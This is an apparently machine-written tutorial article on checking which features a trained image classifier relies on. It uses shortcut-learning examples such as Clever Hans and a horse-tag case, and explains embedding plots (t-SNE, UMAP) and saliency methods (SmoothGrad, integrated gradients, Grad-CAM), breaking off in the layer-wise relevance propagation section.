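# Checking which features a trained classifier relies on: embedding plots and saliency maps as a sanity check

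## What the check asks and the ideas it needs

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as horse or no horse, star or galaxy, healthy lung or pneumonia. Most current classifiers are neural networks, and nobody writes down the rules they use to choose a class. Developers collect labelled examples, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the network, often millions of them, until the outputs match the labels. The developers then measure accuracy on a test set, a part of the same collection that they kept out of training. A high score means that the network uses something in the pictures that goes with the label, but it doesn't show what. Some researchers therefore also use two kinds of visualization to estimate what the network responds to, and ask whether an expert would respond to the same things.

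### Equal scores, different cues

Suppose half of the 1,000 photographs in a test set show horses. Most of the horse pictures came from one agency, which stamps a small tag in the corner, so the tag appears on 95% of the horse pictures and none of the others. One classifier responds to the animal's shape and makes a few ordinary mistakes. Another responds only to the tag. The counts below are invented.

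| Pictures | Number | Shape classifier correct | Tag classifier correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse, with tag | 475 | 463 | 475 |
| Horse, no tag | 25 | 24 | 0 |
| No horse, no tag | 500 | 488 | 500 |
| All | 1,000 | 975 | 975 |

Both classifiers score 97.5%. On a similar collection without tags, the shape classifier should do about as well as before, while the tag classifier would miss every horse and score 50%. The two differ in the row of untagged horses, but only someone who already suspected the tag would sort the pictures that way. If the agency had tagged every horse, that row would be empty and no way of sorting the test set would tell the classifiers apart.

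The animal's shape is the intended cue here, a property of the input that the designers expect the classifier to use. The tag is a shortcut, a property that predicts the label in the available data but has no proper connection to the task. Other authors call a shortcut a "spurious cue" or "spurious correlation". Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that researchers who use one name seldom cite those who use another. They also note that validation and test data often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, so a good score overstates how well the network will do elsewhere.

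Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a real pair of this kind. They compared a deep neural network with an older type of model, a Fisher vector classifier, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 photographs. For horses, the network scored 81.60 and the older model 80.45 in average precision, a measure out of 100 of how well a model ranks the horse pictures above the rest. The difference was not statistically significant, but the older model relied heavily on a copyright tag that appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures, and the network did not. Averaged over all twenty classes, the network scored 72.12 and the older model 59.99, so accuracy was some guide to the better model, but it did not reveal the problem with horses.

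Physicists face a version of the problem when they both train and test on simulated events. Aurisano and Whitehead (2022), in *End-to-end analysis using image classification*, describe a network for a gas-filled particle detector at Michigan State University. After training on simulated events, it reached a perfect F1 score of 1.0 on simulated test events but scored only 0.67 on real ones. F1 combines the share of selected events that belong to the class with the share of the class that the network selects. The drop does not prove that the network used a shortcut, because the physicists could accurately simulate only one of the backgrounds in the real data. Testing on simulated events alone would not have revealed either problem.

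Training often rewards a classifier for using shortcuts. In the invented table, a classifier that answered "horse" for every picture with a tag and used shape for the rest would get 987 pictures right, more than either of the other two classifiers. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around lesions they already thought cancerous. A classifier has to use that ink to reach the highest accuracy on such data.

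D'Amour and colleagues are mainly concerned with a different failure, in which the data support the intended cue but do not favour it over the alternatives. Training then returns one of many equally accurate networks more or less arbitrarily. They show that two runs identical except for the random seed can learn different shortcuts. An audit therefore applies only to the trained network on which it was done, and its result may not hold after retraining.

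*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) reports that when several cues predict the label equally well, networks of quite different designs tend to prefer the same ones. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) traces a network's choice to how well a cue predicts the label and how available it is to the network. A crisp tag in a fixed corner would seem to do well on both counts.

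In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a simple network to separate pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network could therefore classify the training pictures by at least three features: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or position. Nothing in those pictures showed that shape was the intended one. The network learned position, and it did no better than random guessing on new pictures where position no longer matched the class.

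### The horse

Correct predictions that rest on a shortcut are also called Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that became famous in Germany in the early 1900s for tapping out the answers to sums with his hoof. Pfungst's *Clever Hans* (1911) describes the experiments that explained how he did it. Hans got 90 to 100% right, depending on the series, when the questioner knew the answer, but at most 10% when the questioner did not. With large blinders on, he got 89% right if he could see the questioner and 6% if he could not. He was responding to a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without noticing as the taps reached the right number.

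Pfungst had to change the conditions to discover this. Asking Hans more sums in the usual way would not have revealed it, because the questioner always knew the answer and stood in view. Testing the classifier on more pictures from the tagged collection would be just as uninformative.

### The two parts of a classifier

A typical network classifier has two parts. The larger is the feature extractor, a stack of layers that turns the input into a list of numbers, commonly about a thousand of them. That list is the feature vector. The smaller part is a single linear layer, which computes a score for each class. Write *h* for the feature vector. The score for class A is

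*s*(A) = *w*(A) · *h* + *b*(A),

where *w*(A) is a list of weights as long as *h*, the dot means "multiply entry by entry and add up", and *b*(A) is a constant. A last step, the softmax, turns scores into probabilities: it takes the exponential of each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials over all classes. Softmax never changes which class comes out on top.

All the complicated work happens before *h*, and what happens after it is simple enough to reason about. For two inputs with feature vectors *h* and *h′*, the lead of class A over class B differs by (*w*(A) − *w*(B)) · (*h* − *h′*), because the constants cancel. The size of this difference is at most the length of *w*(A) − *w*(B) times the distance between *h* and *h′*. Distances between feature vectors matter because the network must give nearly the same answer for two inputs whose vectors are close enough together.

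The reverse does not follow, because vectors that get the same answer can be far apart. If feature vectors have only two numbers and the final layer ignores the first, then (0, 1) and (10, 1) get identical answers even though they are ten units apart. Aurisano and Whitehead write that in a successfully trained network, examples of one class should lie close together and examples of different classes far apart. This is an expectation about how training usually turns out, and the equations do not guarantee it.

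People can't view a thousand dimensions directly, so auditors draw an embedding plot, a two-dimensional picture in which each dot represents one input's feature vector. They usually make it with t-SNE or UMAP, two methods designed to keep close neighbours close. A plot can look tidy even when the classifier relies on a shortcut. For the tag classifier above, the 475 tagged horses would probably form a clean cluster. The clue to the shortcut would be the 25 untagged horses, which would appear among the pictures with no horse in them.

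A saliency map gives each part of a single input a score that estimates how much that part affects the network's output. The occlusion test, the easiest kind to picture, hides one patch at a time and records how the output changes. For the tag classifier, the corner would get high scores and the horse low ones.

### Tracks and showers

Some of the clearest intended cues come from particle physics, where physicists often call them physical or topological. A physical cue comes from the process that produced the data. A topological cue, in this loose sense, is a feature of a picture's layout, such as how many separate objects it has, whether they are thin lines or spreading sprays, and where they join.

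The standard example is the difference between a track and a shower. A muon, a heavier relative of the electron, loses energy mainly by ionisation (knocking electrons out of the atoms it passes) and leaves a long, thin line of energy deposits. An electron or a photon tends to start a cascade in which each particle produces more particles, so the deposits fan out. This difference holds wherever in the detector the event happens and whichever way the particle travels. It also holds in both real and simulated data, because it comes from the physics. A network that separated muons from electrons by their position in the frame, or by a quirk of the simulation, might be as accurate as one that used track and shower shapes, but physicists would be right to trust it less.

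### Two questions

An auditor uses embedding plots to examine which inputs a trained network treats as similar, and saliency maps to examine which parts of an input affect its output. The auditor then judges whether both results fit the features the network was meant to use.

An embedding plot shows which inputs the network groups together, but not what they have in common. A saliency map shows which parts of an input influence the network's output, but not which property of those parts matters. Geirhos and colleagues show a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture, which standard networks label an elephant. A saliency map for such a network could highlight the animal and look fine, even though the network relied on skin texture and ignored shape.

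Sometimes the location of the features a classifier relies on is enough to suggest a problem. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) describes a study by Haynes and colleagues, who hid the lungs in chest X-rays and found that certain COVID-19 classifiers performed as well as before, so information outside the lungs was enough for them to reach that performance.

Aurisano and Whitehead acknowledge that physicists inspect embedding plots and saliency maps by eye to see whether the network's behaviour looks reasonable, and that no single number measures success for every network. It is therefore important to define "reasonable" before looking at the figures, so that the results don't influence the definition.

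### Writing the expectations down first

A saliency map is easy to explain after the fact, whatever it highlights. If it highlights a horse's legs, we can say the network has learned posture; if the ears, that it has learned heads; if the grass, that it makes sensible use of context. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, compare this sort of inspection to a Rorschach test, where people see in inkblots what they bring with them, and warn that it invites cherry-picking. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), a survey of saliency maps for game-playing programs, quotes a claim that a program had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, a claim that would be hard to refute with any observation.

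Particle physicists have long guarded against a similar temptation by not looking at the answer until the analysis is complete, a practice described in *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*. According to *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019), physicists now fix the selection rules for many or most analyses before anyone "opens the box". In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) propose a comparable practice for machine learning, in which researchers fill in one part of a form before training and another before testing.

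The equivalent for an audit is a short list that someone writes and dates before seeing any plot or map. Here is an invented example for a network that separates muons from electrons in detector images.

| What the auditor will examine | Expectation | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding plot of 2,000 test images | Muons and electrons form separate groups, with short tracks and faint showers in between | Images group by position in the detector or by simulation run |
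| Saliency maps of 100 electrons, drawn at random | The highest scores fall on the shower | In more than 10 maps, the highest score falls on empty pixels |
| Saliency maps of 100 muons, drawn at random | Scores spread along the track | In more than 10 maps, the scores bunch where the track leaves the frame |
| All misclassified images | Mostly short or overlapping tracks | Long, clean tracks are common among the errors |

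The thresholds are arbitrary, and 15 would work as well as 10, as long as the auditor cannot change them later. The row about the edge of the frame is there because long tracks often run out of the picture, so the network could label an image "muon" whenever something touches the border, without having learned anything about tracks.

The list also needs a rule for unclear cases. Before Pfungst switched to large blinders, he used a smaller pair, and in 39 of 108 tests with them he could not tell whether Hans had seen the questioner. Hans answered 72% of these unclear tests correctly. Hans's owner, Wilhelm von Osten, counted them as tests in which the horse could not see, which made it look as though Hans could answer without seeing the questioner. A map that two readers interpret differently should likewise count as undecided, never as a pass.

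A written prediction helps little if the same person makes it, runs the test and judges the result. Von Osten believed that Hans could hear a questioner's silent inner speech, and predicted that the horse would fail whenever something blocked the sound. Hans answered wrongly in 95% of 20 tests with the sound supposedly blocked, and correctly in all 28 tests without the block. When Pfungst repeated the tests, Hans also answered correctly in the blocked condition, and did just as well when Pfungst did not even think the question. Pfungst attributed von Osten's results to autosuggestion. This is why the table includes random draws, and it is also a reason to have someone other than the network's developers read the maps.

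*Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (2023) objects that blinding can severely hamper the search for systematic errors and can rule out the study of unexpected events. The objection has force here because the most valuable thing an audit can find is a shortcut that nobody thought to list. The auditor can still look beyond the list, but must report what it predicted separately from any other findings, and treat a surprise as a suspicion that needs its own test.

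When a network doesn't match an expert's expectation, that needs a test too, because the expert may be wrong. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the intended solution depends on who is judging, and that in medicine the aim may be to do better than people do. A network that ignores what radiologists look at could have found a shortcut or a sign of disease that radiologists miss, and the pictures alone are often not enough to tell which.

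## Making an embedding plot and judging its clusters

Before running t-SNE or UMAP, the auditor makes most of the choices that determine what an embedding plot can reveal: which layer of the network to use, which inputs to sample and how to colour the points. Colouring the points badly is enough to hide a shortcut that the plot would otherwise show clearly.

### Layer, sample and colours

The usual choice is the layer that outputs the feature vector *h*, because the network computes its class scores from *h* alone. Plotting the class scores themselves would be nearly circular, because training pushes the scores of different classes apart and almost any accurate classifier would produce well-separated clusters. Both methods accept any list of numbers, and some researchers use them on saliency maps instead.

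The inputs should come from the test set, since a network often fits its training examples more closely than new ones. A random sample represents common cases well but may include few rare ones. For example, 200 pictures drawn at random from the invented horse collection would include about five of the 25 untagged horses, and five dots are easy to miss. An auditor who suspects a particular cue can instead draw equal numbers from every combination of class and cue.

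In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) examined ten pathology foundation models, which are networks trained on large collections of tissue images so that others can build classifiers on their feature vectors. They took ten slides for each available combination of five cancer types and five medical centres, and ten small patches from each slide, 2,000 in total.

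t-SNE and UMAP never receive the labels. The auditor adds them afterwards as colours, and can colour the same dots several times. Colouring by true class shows whether the classes form groups. Colouring by predicted class shows whether the dots in the wrong group are the ones the network gets wrong. It is also worth colouring by every available nuisance variable, a property that should not affect the answer, such as the instrument, the site or, for many tasks in particle physics, the energy of the event.

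De Jong and colleagues' plot for a model named Phikon-v2 showed some grouping when they coloured the dots by cancer type, but almost perfect clusters when they coloured them by medical centre. Centres differ in how they stain and scan tissue, and colouring by cancer type alone would not have revealed how strongly those differences shaped the feature vectors.

The review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) also recommends colouring the dots by details such as collection site and date. It advises plotting them in random order, so that a large class doesn't cover a small one, and leaving tick marks off the axes, because the distances between clusters in these plots are not meaningful.

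The auditor can colour the dots only by variables that someone recorded. To check for anything else, they have to open the images behind the dots, starting with dots that sit in the middle of another class.

### How t-SNE places the dots

Number the inputs from 1 to *n*, and write *D*(i,j) for the squared distance between the feature vectors of inputs i and j. t-SNE first turns these distances into input affinities:

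*p*(j|i) = exp(−*D*(i,j) / 2σ(i)²) / Σ exp(−*D*(i,k) / 2σ(i)²),

where the sum runs over every input k other than i. For a fixed i the affinities add up to 1, and nearly all of that total goes to the closest neighbours. t-SNE then averages the two directions, so that *p*(i,j) = (*p*(j|i) + *p*(i|j)) / 2*n*.

The width σ(i) controls how far input i's neighbourhood extends. The user chooses one perplexity for the whole plot, and the program adjusts σ(i) for each input until its affinities have that perplexity. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the entropy of the affinities, measured in bits. If input i spread its affinity evenly over 30 neighbours and gave none to the rest, its perplexity would be exactly 30, so perplexity is a rough count of neighbours. Inputs in crowded regions get a small σ(i) and inputs in sparse regions a large one, so the size of a cluster in the plot doesn't reliably show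 how spread out its feature vectors are.

The dots have affinities too. With *E*(i,j) for the squared distance between dots i and j,

*q*(i,j) = (1 + *E*(i,j))⁻¹ / Σ (1 + *E*(k,l))⁻¹,

where the sum runs over all pairs of different dots. t-SNE looks for positions that make the two sets of affinities as similar as possible, which it measures by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ *p*(i,j) log( *p*(i,j) / *q*(i,j) ).

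The sum is zero when every *q* equals its *p*. A pair with a large *p* and a small *q* adds a lot to it, so drawing close neighbours far apart increases the sum much more than drawing distant inputs close together.

In the standard version, the dots start at random positions near the centre and move in small steps that reduce the divergence. Each step pulls a pair of dots together if *p* is larger than *q* and pushes them apart if *p* is smaller. Programs usually multiply every *p* by a constant such as 12 during the first few hundred steps. This is called early exaggeration, and it strengthens the pull and gathers the clusters. The dots can settle into many different arrangements, so two runs on the same data may give different plots.

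UMAP belongs to the same family. Its most important difference, according to de Bodt and colleagues, is that it pulls neighbours together more strongly, which makes clusters tighter and more distinct. Users set the number of neighbours, which serves the same purpose as perplexity, and a minimum distance, which limits how closely the dots can be packed.

### From clusters in the data to clusters in the plot, and back

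If the feature vectors form distinct clusters, t-SNE will show them under fairly general conditions. In *Clustering with t-SNE, Provably*, Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) proved that if the points in a cluster have enough affinity for one another and very little for points outside the cluster, their dots contract into a small ball at an exponential rate during the early exaggeration phase. The proof does not rule out two balls ending up in the same place, though they consider this extremely unlikely with a random start.

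*An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (Arora, Hu and Kothari, 2018) closed that gap for clusters that meet two conditions. Within each cluster, the squared distances between points must concentrate around a single value *b*. Between two clusters, every squared distance must be at least 1 + γ log *n* times the larger of the two clusters' *b* values. The same γ sets how tightly the distances within a cluster must concentrate. If both conditions hold and no cluster is too small, t-SNE with early exaggeration very probably places each dot at least twice as far from any dot in another cluster as from any dot in its own.

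Both theorems assume that the data are clustered, which is what an auditor is trying to infer from clusters in the plot. Linderman and Steinerberger do argue from the plot to the data, writing that *k* clusters in the plot mean *k* clusters in the data, but they still assume that the data are clustered.

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) show in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that the inference fails without this assumption. They measure clusters by the silhouette score. For one point, *a* is its average distance to the other members of its cluster, and *b* is its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The point's score is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of *a* and *b*. It ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 for no separation. The score of a dataset is the average over its points.

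They prove that for any clustered dataset and any fraction ε between 0 and 1, there is another dataset whose silhouette score is ε times the original's. t-SNE can settle into exactly the same arrangements for both datasets, at every perplexity. In the extreme case, a plot with a perfect silhouette score of 1 can come from data with a score arbitrarily close to 0.

For example, suppose six feature vectors form two groups of three, with squared distances of 1 within a group and 100 between groups. Suppose we then add 10,000 to every squared distance.

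| | Within a group | Between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance, original | 1 | 100 |
| Squared distance, impostor | 10,001 | 10,100 |
| Distance, original | 1 | 10 |
| Distance, impostor | 100.005 | 100.499 |
| Affinity *p*(j\|i), both datasets | 0.49996 | 0.000025 |

The affinities in the last row use 2σ(i)² = 10, which gives a perplexity of almost exactly 2. Adding 10,000 to every squared distance multiplies the numerator of *p*(j|i) and every term of its denominator by exp(−10,000 / 2σ(i)²). The factor cancels, so every *p* is unchanged, and t-SNE uses no other information about the vectors. But the silhouette score falls from 0.9 in the original, where the groups are ten times as far apart as their members are, to about 0.005 in the impostor, where all six vectors are almost equally far from one another.

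We can easily construct such data by adding one new coordinate per image to the original vectors. Each new coordinate is about 70.7 for its own image and 0 for all the others. Any two vectors then differ in two of the new coordinates, and each difference adds 5,000 to the squared distance between them.

Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring such quirks can be useful, because they are often noise. A final layer that gives the extra coordinates no weight is as accurate on the impostor as on the original. Tight clusters in the plot are therefore compatible with a good classifier, but they don't show that the network gives similar feature vectors to images of the same class.

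The problem also arises outside contrived data, because distances in random data with hundreds or thousands of dimensions tend to become nearly equal. When Bergam and colleagues drew points from two overlapping clouds in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, the distances grew increasingly alike, but the t-SNE plots kept showing much the same two clusters. They also built an impostor of a real dataset of 2,638 cells, and its t-SNE plot was almost indistinguishable from the original's. With UMAP, the clusters changed position but were just as clearly separated.

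The same cancellation lets nearly identical datasets produce very different plots. Suppose a second set of six vectors has three groups of two, again with squared distances of 1 and 100. After adding 10,000 to every squared distance in both sets, each pair's squared distance is within 1% of its value in the other set, yet t-SNE can draw two groups for one and three for the other. More generally, Bergam and colleagues prove that for any two plots t-SNE can produce, and any margin however small, there are two datasets that produce those plots and whose distances agree within that margin.

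t-SNE plots can also hide outliers. Bergam and colleagues prove that for large datasets, the gap between one distant dot and all the others cannot exceed about 3.27 times the width of the rest of the plot, however extreme the outlier is in the data. This is because each input's affinities add up to 1 even if its nearest neighbour is very far away, so its dot is always pulled towards the others. In practice the gap was rarely more than 0.2 times that width. In a sample of 5,050 financial records that included 50 frauds, t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the ordinary records, while principal component analysis (PCA), an older method that projects the data onto the directions of greatest variation, kept most of them apart.

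A corrupted image, or an input unlike anything in training, therefore may not stand alone at the edge of the plot. A PCA plot, or a list of the feature vectors farthest from their nearest neighbours, is a better way to find such inputs.

t-SNE may also place ambiguous inputs inside clusters instead of between them. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, ran t-SNE on a network's feature vectors for CIFAR-10, a public collection of small photographs in ten classes. Some images that were ambiguous to the network appeared inside well-separated clusters. The invented checklist for muons and electrons expects short tracks and faint showers to lie between the two groups. If that space is empty, t-SNE could be the cause, and those events might still be borderline for the network.

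### Checks that do not depend on one plot

Critics have compared these plots to reading tea leaves, but De Bodt and colleagues defend them as a way to notice things nobody was looking for, including wrong labels, duplicated samples and differences between batches of data. They add that people should independently test any pattern they notice and should not use the two-dimensional coordinates in further calculations.

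The easiest check is to redraw the plot with several random seeds and several perplexities. Liu and colleagues sampled 500 points from two overlapping clouds, ran t-SNE at perplexities of 5 and 50, and found that low perplexity tends to break the plot into small fragments that do not exist in the data. A cluster that appears only at the lowest perplexity is therefore weak evidence of a real group.

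Agreement between seeds doesn't show that a cluster is real, because noise in the sample can produce the same pattern in every run. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) ran UMAP up to 1,000 times on each of 31 datasets. The number of visible clusters changed from run to run for a dataset of circles in three dimensions. But the plots of a single featureless cloud of random points were almost identical, and they all showed dense and sparse patches that reflected only noise in the sample.

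Nylund and colleagues therefore suggest changing the data slightly between runs, either by adding a little noise or by leaving out some points. Leaving out points also guards against a weakness that Bergam and colleagues discovered. When they added one point at the average of 400 points that t-SNE had drawn as two clean clusters, the clusters disappeared from the plot. New seeds would not remove such a point, but if each run used a random half of the data, about half of the runs would exclude it.

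Other checks use the feature vectors directly, without a plot. To measure nearest-neighbour agreement, the auditor finds the closest feature vectors to each input and counts how many share its class, then repeats the count for a nuisance variable and compares the two. De Jong and colleagues counted matches among the 50 nearest neighbours of every patch, then divided the number of matches in cancer type by the number in medical centre. A value above 1 means that neighbours share a cancer type more often than a medical centre. Nine of the ten models scored below 1, including Phikon-v2 at 0.74. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2.

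That ratio depends on the number of categories. This study had five cancer types and five centres, so the comparison is reasonable. With two equally common classes and twenty equally common sites, feature vectors that carried no information would give a ratio of 10.

De Jong and colleagues also examined the effect on predictions. They classified each patch by a vote among its nearest neighbours and looked at the neighbours responsible for the errors. By chance, 20% of these neighbours would come from the same centre as the misclassified patch, but for Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest ones did.

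The silhouette score can detect an impostor dataset if the auditor computes it from the feature vectors, but nearest-neighbour agreement cannot, because adding a constant to every squared distance leaves the order of the neighbours unchanged. The auditor can also compute the silhouette score for a nuisance variable, where a high score is a warning. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) reports a silhouette-based index that treats each medical centre as a cluster. Among the models it compares, PLIP had the highest value, 0.686, and KEEP the lowest, 0.028.

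Neither measure has an inherent threshold for a good score, so it helps to compute both for an untrained network of the same design, with random weights. Any grouping there comes from the images and the architecture, not from learning. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, gives the example of a small network that separates cats from cars using feature vectors of only 16 numbers. After training, 78% of the test images had a nearest neighbour of the same class. Before training, about 62% did, which is already above the 50% expected by chance with equal classes, perhaps because cats and cars differ in simple ways such as colour. Training therefore accounts for about 16 percentage points, whereas comparing 78% with chance would suggest 28.

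Birchfield measured agreement between dots in the t-SNE plot, so his figures include any distortion t-SNE added. An auditor should repeat the calculation on the feature vectors. Even then, the baseline shows only how much training changed the grouping, because a network that learned to recognise the tag on the horse pictures would also score higher than its untrained version.

### A cautious reading and a bold one

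In *Sex Estimation from Footwear Outsole Impressions Using CNN Transfer Learning*, Niu, Song and Shen (2026) trained networks to predict a wearer's recorded sex from scans of shoe soles. They drew UMAP plots for four network designs, with dots coloured by sex, and all four showed visible separation. But they describe the plots as "exploratory summaries of the feature space", not as direct evidence of the features the networks use.

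Niu and colleagues' own results support the caution. ResNet-50 had the most distinct clusters and the highest silhouette score, 0.72. Yet when they trained a separate classifier on feature vectors from networks not trained on shoe prints, ResNet-50's vectors gave the lowest accuracy of the four, 82%, against 93% for EfficientNet-B0. When they trained the networks fully on the shoe prints, ResNet-50 ranked third. VGG16's classes looked the most overlapped, but its silhouette score was 0.68, nearly as high as ResNet-50's. They computed these scores on the UMAP coordinates, so any exaggeration in the plot also affects them.

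Their data also show how neighbour counts can mislead. The collection holds five scans of each shoe, and a scan's nearest neighbours are probably the other four, which always share its label. Agreement would be high even if the network had learned only to recognise individual shoes. An auditor should exclude neighbours from the same shoe, or in other datasets the same patient or recording, before counting.

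In *LUNCH*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) read much more into a similar plot. Their network sorts brief bursts of gamma rays and other high-energy signals, recorded by the Fermi satellite, into five classes, including solar flares and cosmic gamma-ray bursts. Its accuracy on test data was 97.23%. The UMAP plot shows a separate cluster for each class, and their abstract describes this as "confirming physical interpretability".

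The clusters are weak evidence for that. The final layer could hardly reach 97% accuracy unless the feature vectors of different classes were already separable, so the plot adds little to the accuracy figure. It would look much the same if the network relied on a detector quirk that happened to correlate with the class. The settings may also have made the clusters look more distinct. Zhang and colleagues tried between 2 and 50 neighbours and chose 3, well below the default of 15. Liu and colleagues link small neighbourhoods to false fragments in t-SNE and report similar patterns in related methods.

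Zhang and colleagues also plotted events that Fermi's standard software could not classify with confidence. Most lay along the boundaries between clusters, and the team concluded that these were largely transitional or hybrid events "rather than entirely novel phenomena", although elsewhere in the paper they say that some could be novel. The events' positions can't settle whether any are novel. In experiments by Bergam and colleagues, UMAP, like t-SNE, often placed outliers inside clusters, so a few novel events might not appear separate from the clusters. Faint events might also end up at the boundaries because a noisy signal gives the network little information to classify them by.

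Zhang and colleagues examined uncertain events by hand and found some with mixed features, which is better evidence than the plot. They say that confirming the candidates will usually take data from several satellites. Colouring the dots by brightness would be a quick first test of whether the boundary events are hybrids or just faint.

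## Making saliency maps and testing whether they describe the model

Two methods can produce contradictory saliency maps for the same network and picture without either map being wrong, because the methods measure different things.

*S*(x) is the network's score for one chosen class on input x, and x(i) is one number in that input, such as the brightness of pixel i. Most auditors choose the class the network predicted, but for a misclassified image a second map for the true class is often more useful. The auditor also chooses whether to use the score or the softmax probability. These can give different maps because a pixel can raise the probability of "horse" just by lowering the score for "cow".

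### Gradients and smoothed gradients

The input gradient is the derivative ∂*S*/∂x(i), the rate at which the score changes when pixel i changes very slightly. One backward pass through the network computes it for every pixel.

Drawing these values as a map involves more choices than most captions mention. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) got clearer maps of ordinary photographs by ignoring the sign of the gradient, because a dark ball on a bright background can have a negative gradient where a white ball on a dark background has a positive one. The sign does carry information for handwritten digits that are always white. They also capped the highest values at the 99th percentile, because a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black.

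Gradient maps tend to look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues changed a picture by amounts too small for a person to see and found that the derivative for a single pixel fluctuated sharply. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients of *n* noisy copies of the input:

SmoothGrad(i) = (1/*n*) Σ ∂*S*(x + *g*(k))/∂x(i),

where *g*(1) to *g*(*n*) are random noise with standard deviation σ. Noise of 10–20% of the pixel range worked well, and more than 50 copies made little visible difference. But they judged the maps by eye, partly by whether the highlights fell on the object. They acknowledge that a speckled map could be a faithful description of the network, in which case smoothing removes real information.

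### A function on which the methods disagree

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one input, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). Its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, yet setting x to 0 lowers the output by 1. A real classifier's output can level off in the same way once a picture contains plenty of evidence for a class.

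Their method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input b to the actual input:

IG(i) = (x(i) − b(i)) × ∫ ∂*S*(b + *t*(x − b))/∂x(i) d*t*, with *t* running from 0 to 1.

In the example with b = 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the result is 2 × 1/2 = 1.

| Calculation for f at x = 2 | Result |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 |
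| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.2 | almost exactly 0 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 1 | 0.16 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 1 | 0 |
| Drop in output when 0 replaces x | 1 |
| Drop in output when 1 replaces x | 0 |

All seven results are correct. The gradient measures how the output responds to a tiny change in x, while integrated gradients account for the difference between the output at x and the output at the baseline. For any differentiable network, the integrated gradients of all pixels add up to exactly that difference, a property called completeness. Programs approximate the integral with 20 to 300 steps, so Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the total is close to the difference.

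The baseline for images is usually black. A pixel that is already black then has x(i) − b(i) = 0, so its score is zero however the network uses it. One row of the invented checklist for muons and electrons counts an electron map as a failure if the highest score falls on empty pixels. If those pixels have the value 0, that row would be a poor test because almost any network would pass it.

Integrated gradients also depend on the choice of a straight-line path from the baseline to the input. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that other paths preserve the same formal properties, except possibly equal treatment of interchangeable inputs. Another option is to average over several paths, as the Shapley method does by switching the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time and averaging over every order. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with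 baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients attribute the whole output of 1 to x₁, while the Shapley method attributes 1/2 to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

### Grad-CAM

Inside a convolutional network, each layer produces a stack of small grids called feature maps, and each grid records where in the picture one learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM*, usually works with the last convolutional layer. Write *A*(k,i,j) for the value of feature map k at position (i,j), and *Z* for the number of positions. The method first computes one weight per feature map, the average gradient of the score over that map:

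α(k) = (1/*Z*) Σ ∂*S*/∂*A*(k,i,j).

It then adds the feature maps together with these weights and replaces negative totals with zero:

Grad-CAM(i,j) = max(0, Σ α(k) *A*(k,i,j)).

The result is a coarse estimate of which regions contain patterns that raise the score for the chosen class. For VGG-16, a widely used network, the grid is 14 by 14, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of a standard 224-pixel picture. The smooth blob in a published figure comes from stretching that grid. The zero cut-off removes evidence against the class from the map. Using an earlier layer gives a finer map, but one that distinguishes classes less well.

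In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, Draelos and Carin (2020) found that averaging the gradients can make Grad-CAM highlight places the network did not use. Suppose a feature map has two cells, both with value 1, and the score depends only on the first, so the gradients are 1 and 0. The average gradient is 1/2, so Grad-CAM gives both cells 1/2. HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own gradient before adding the feature maps together, which gives 1 and 0.

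### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the class score and shares it out backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. Let *a*(j) be the output of unit j, *w*(j,k) the weight of its connection to unit k in the next layer, and *R*(k) the relevance that unit k has already received. In the basic rule,

*R*(j) = Σ *R*(k) × *a*(j)*w*(j,k) / Σ *a*(l)*w*(l,k),

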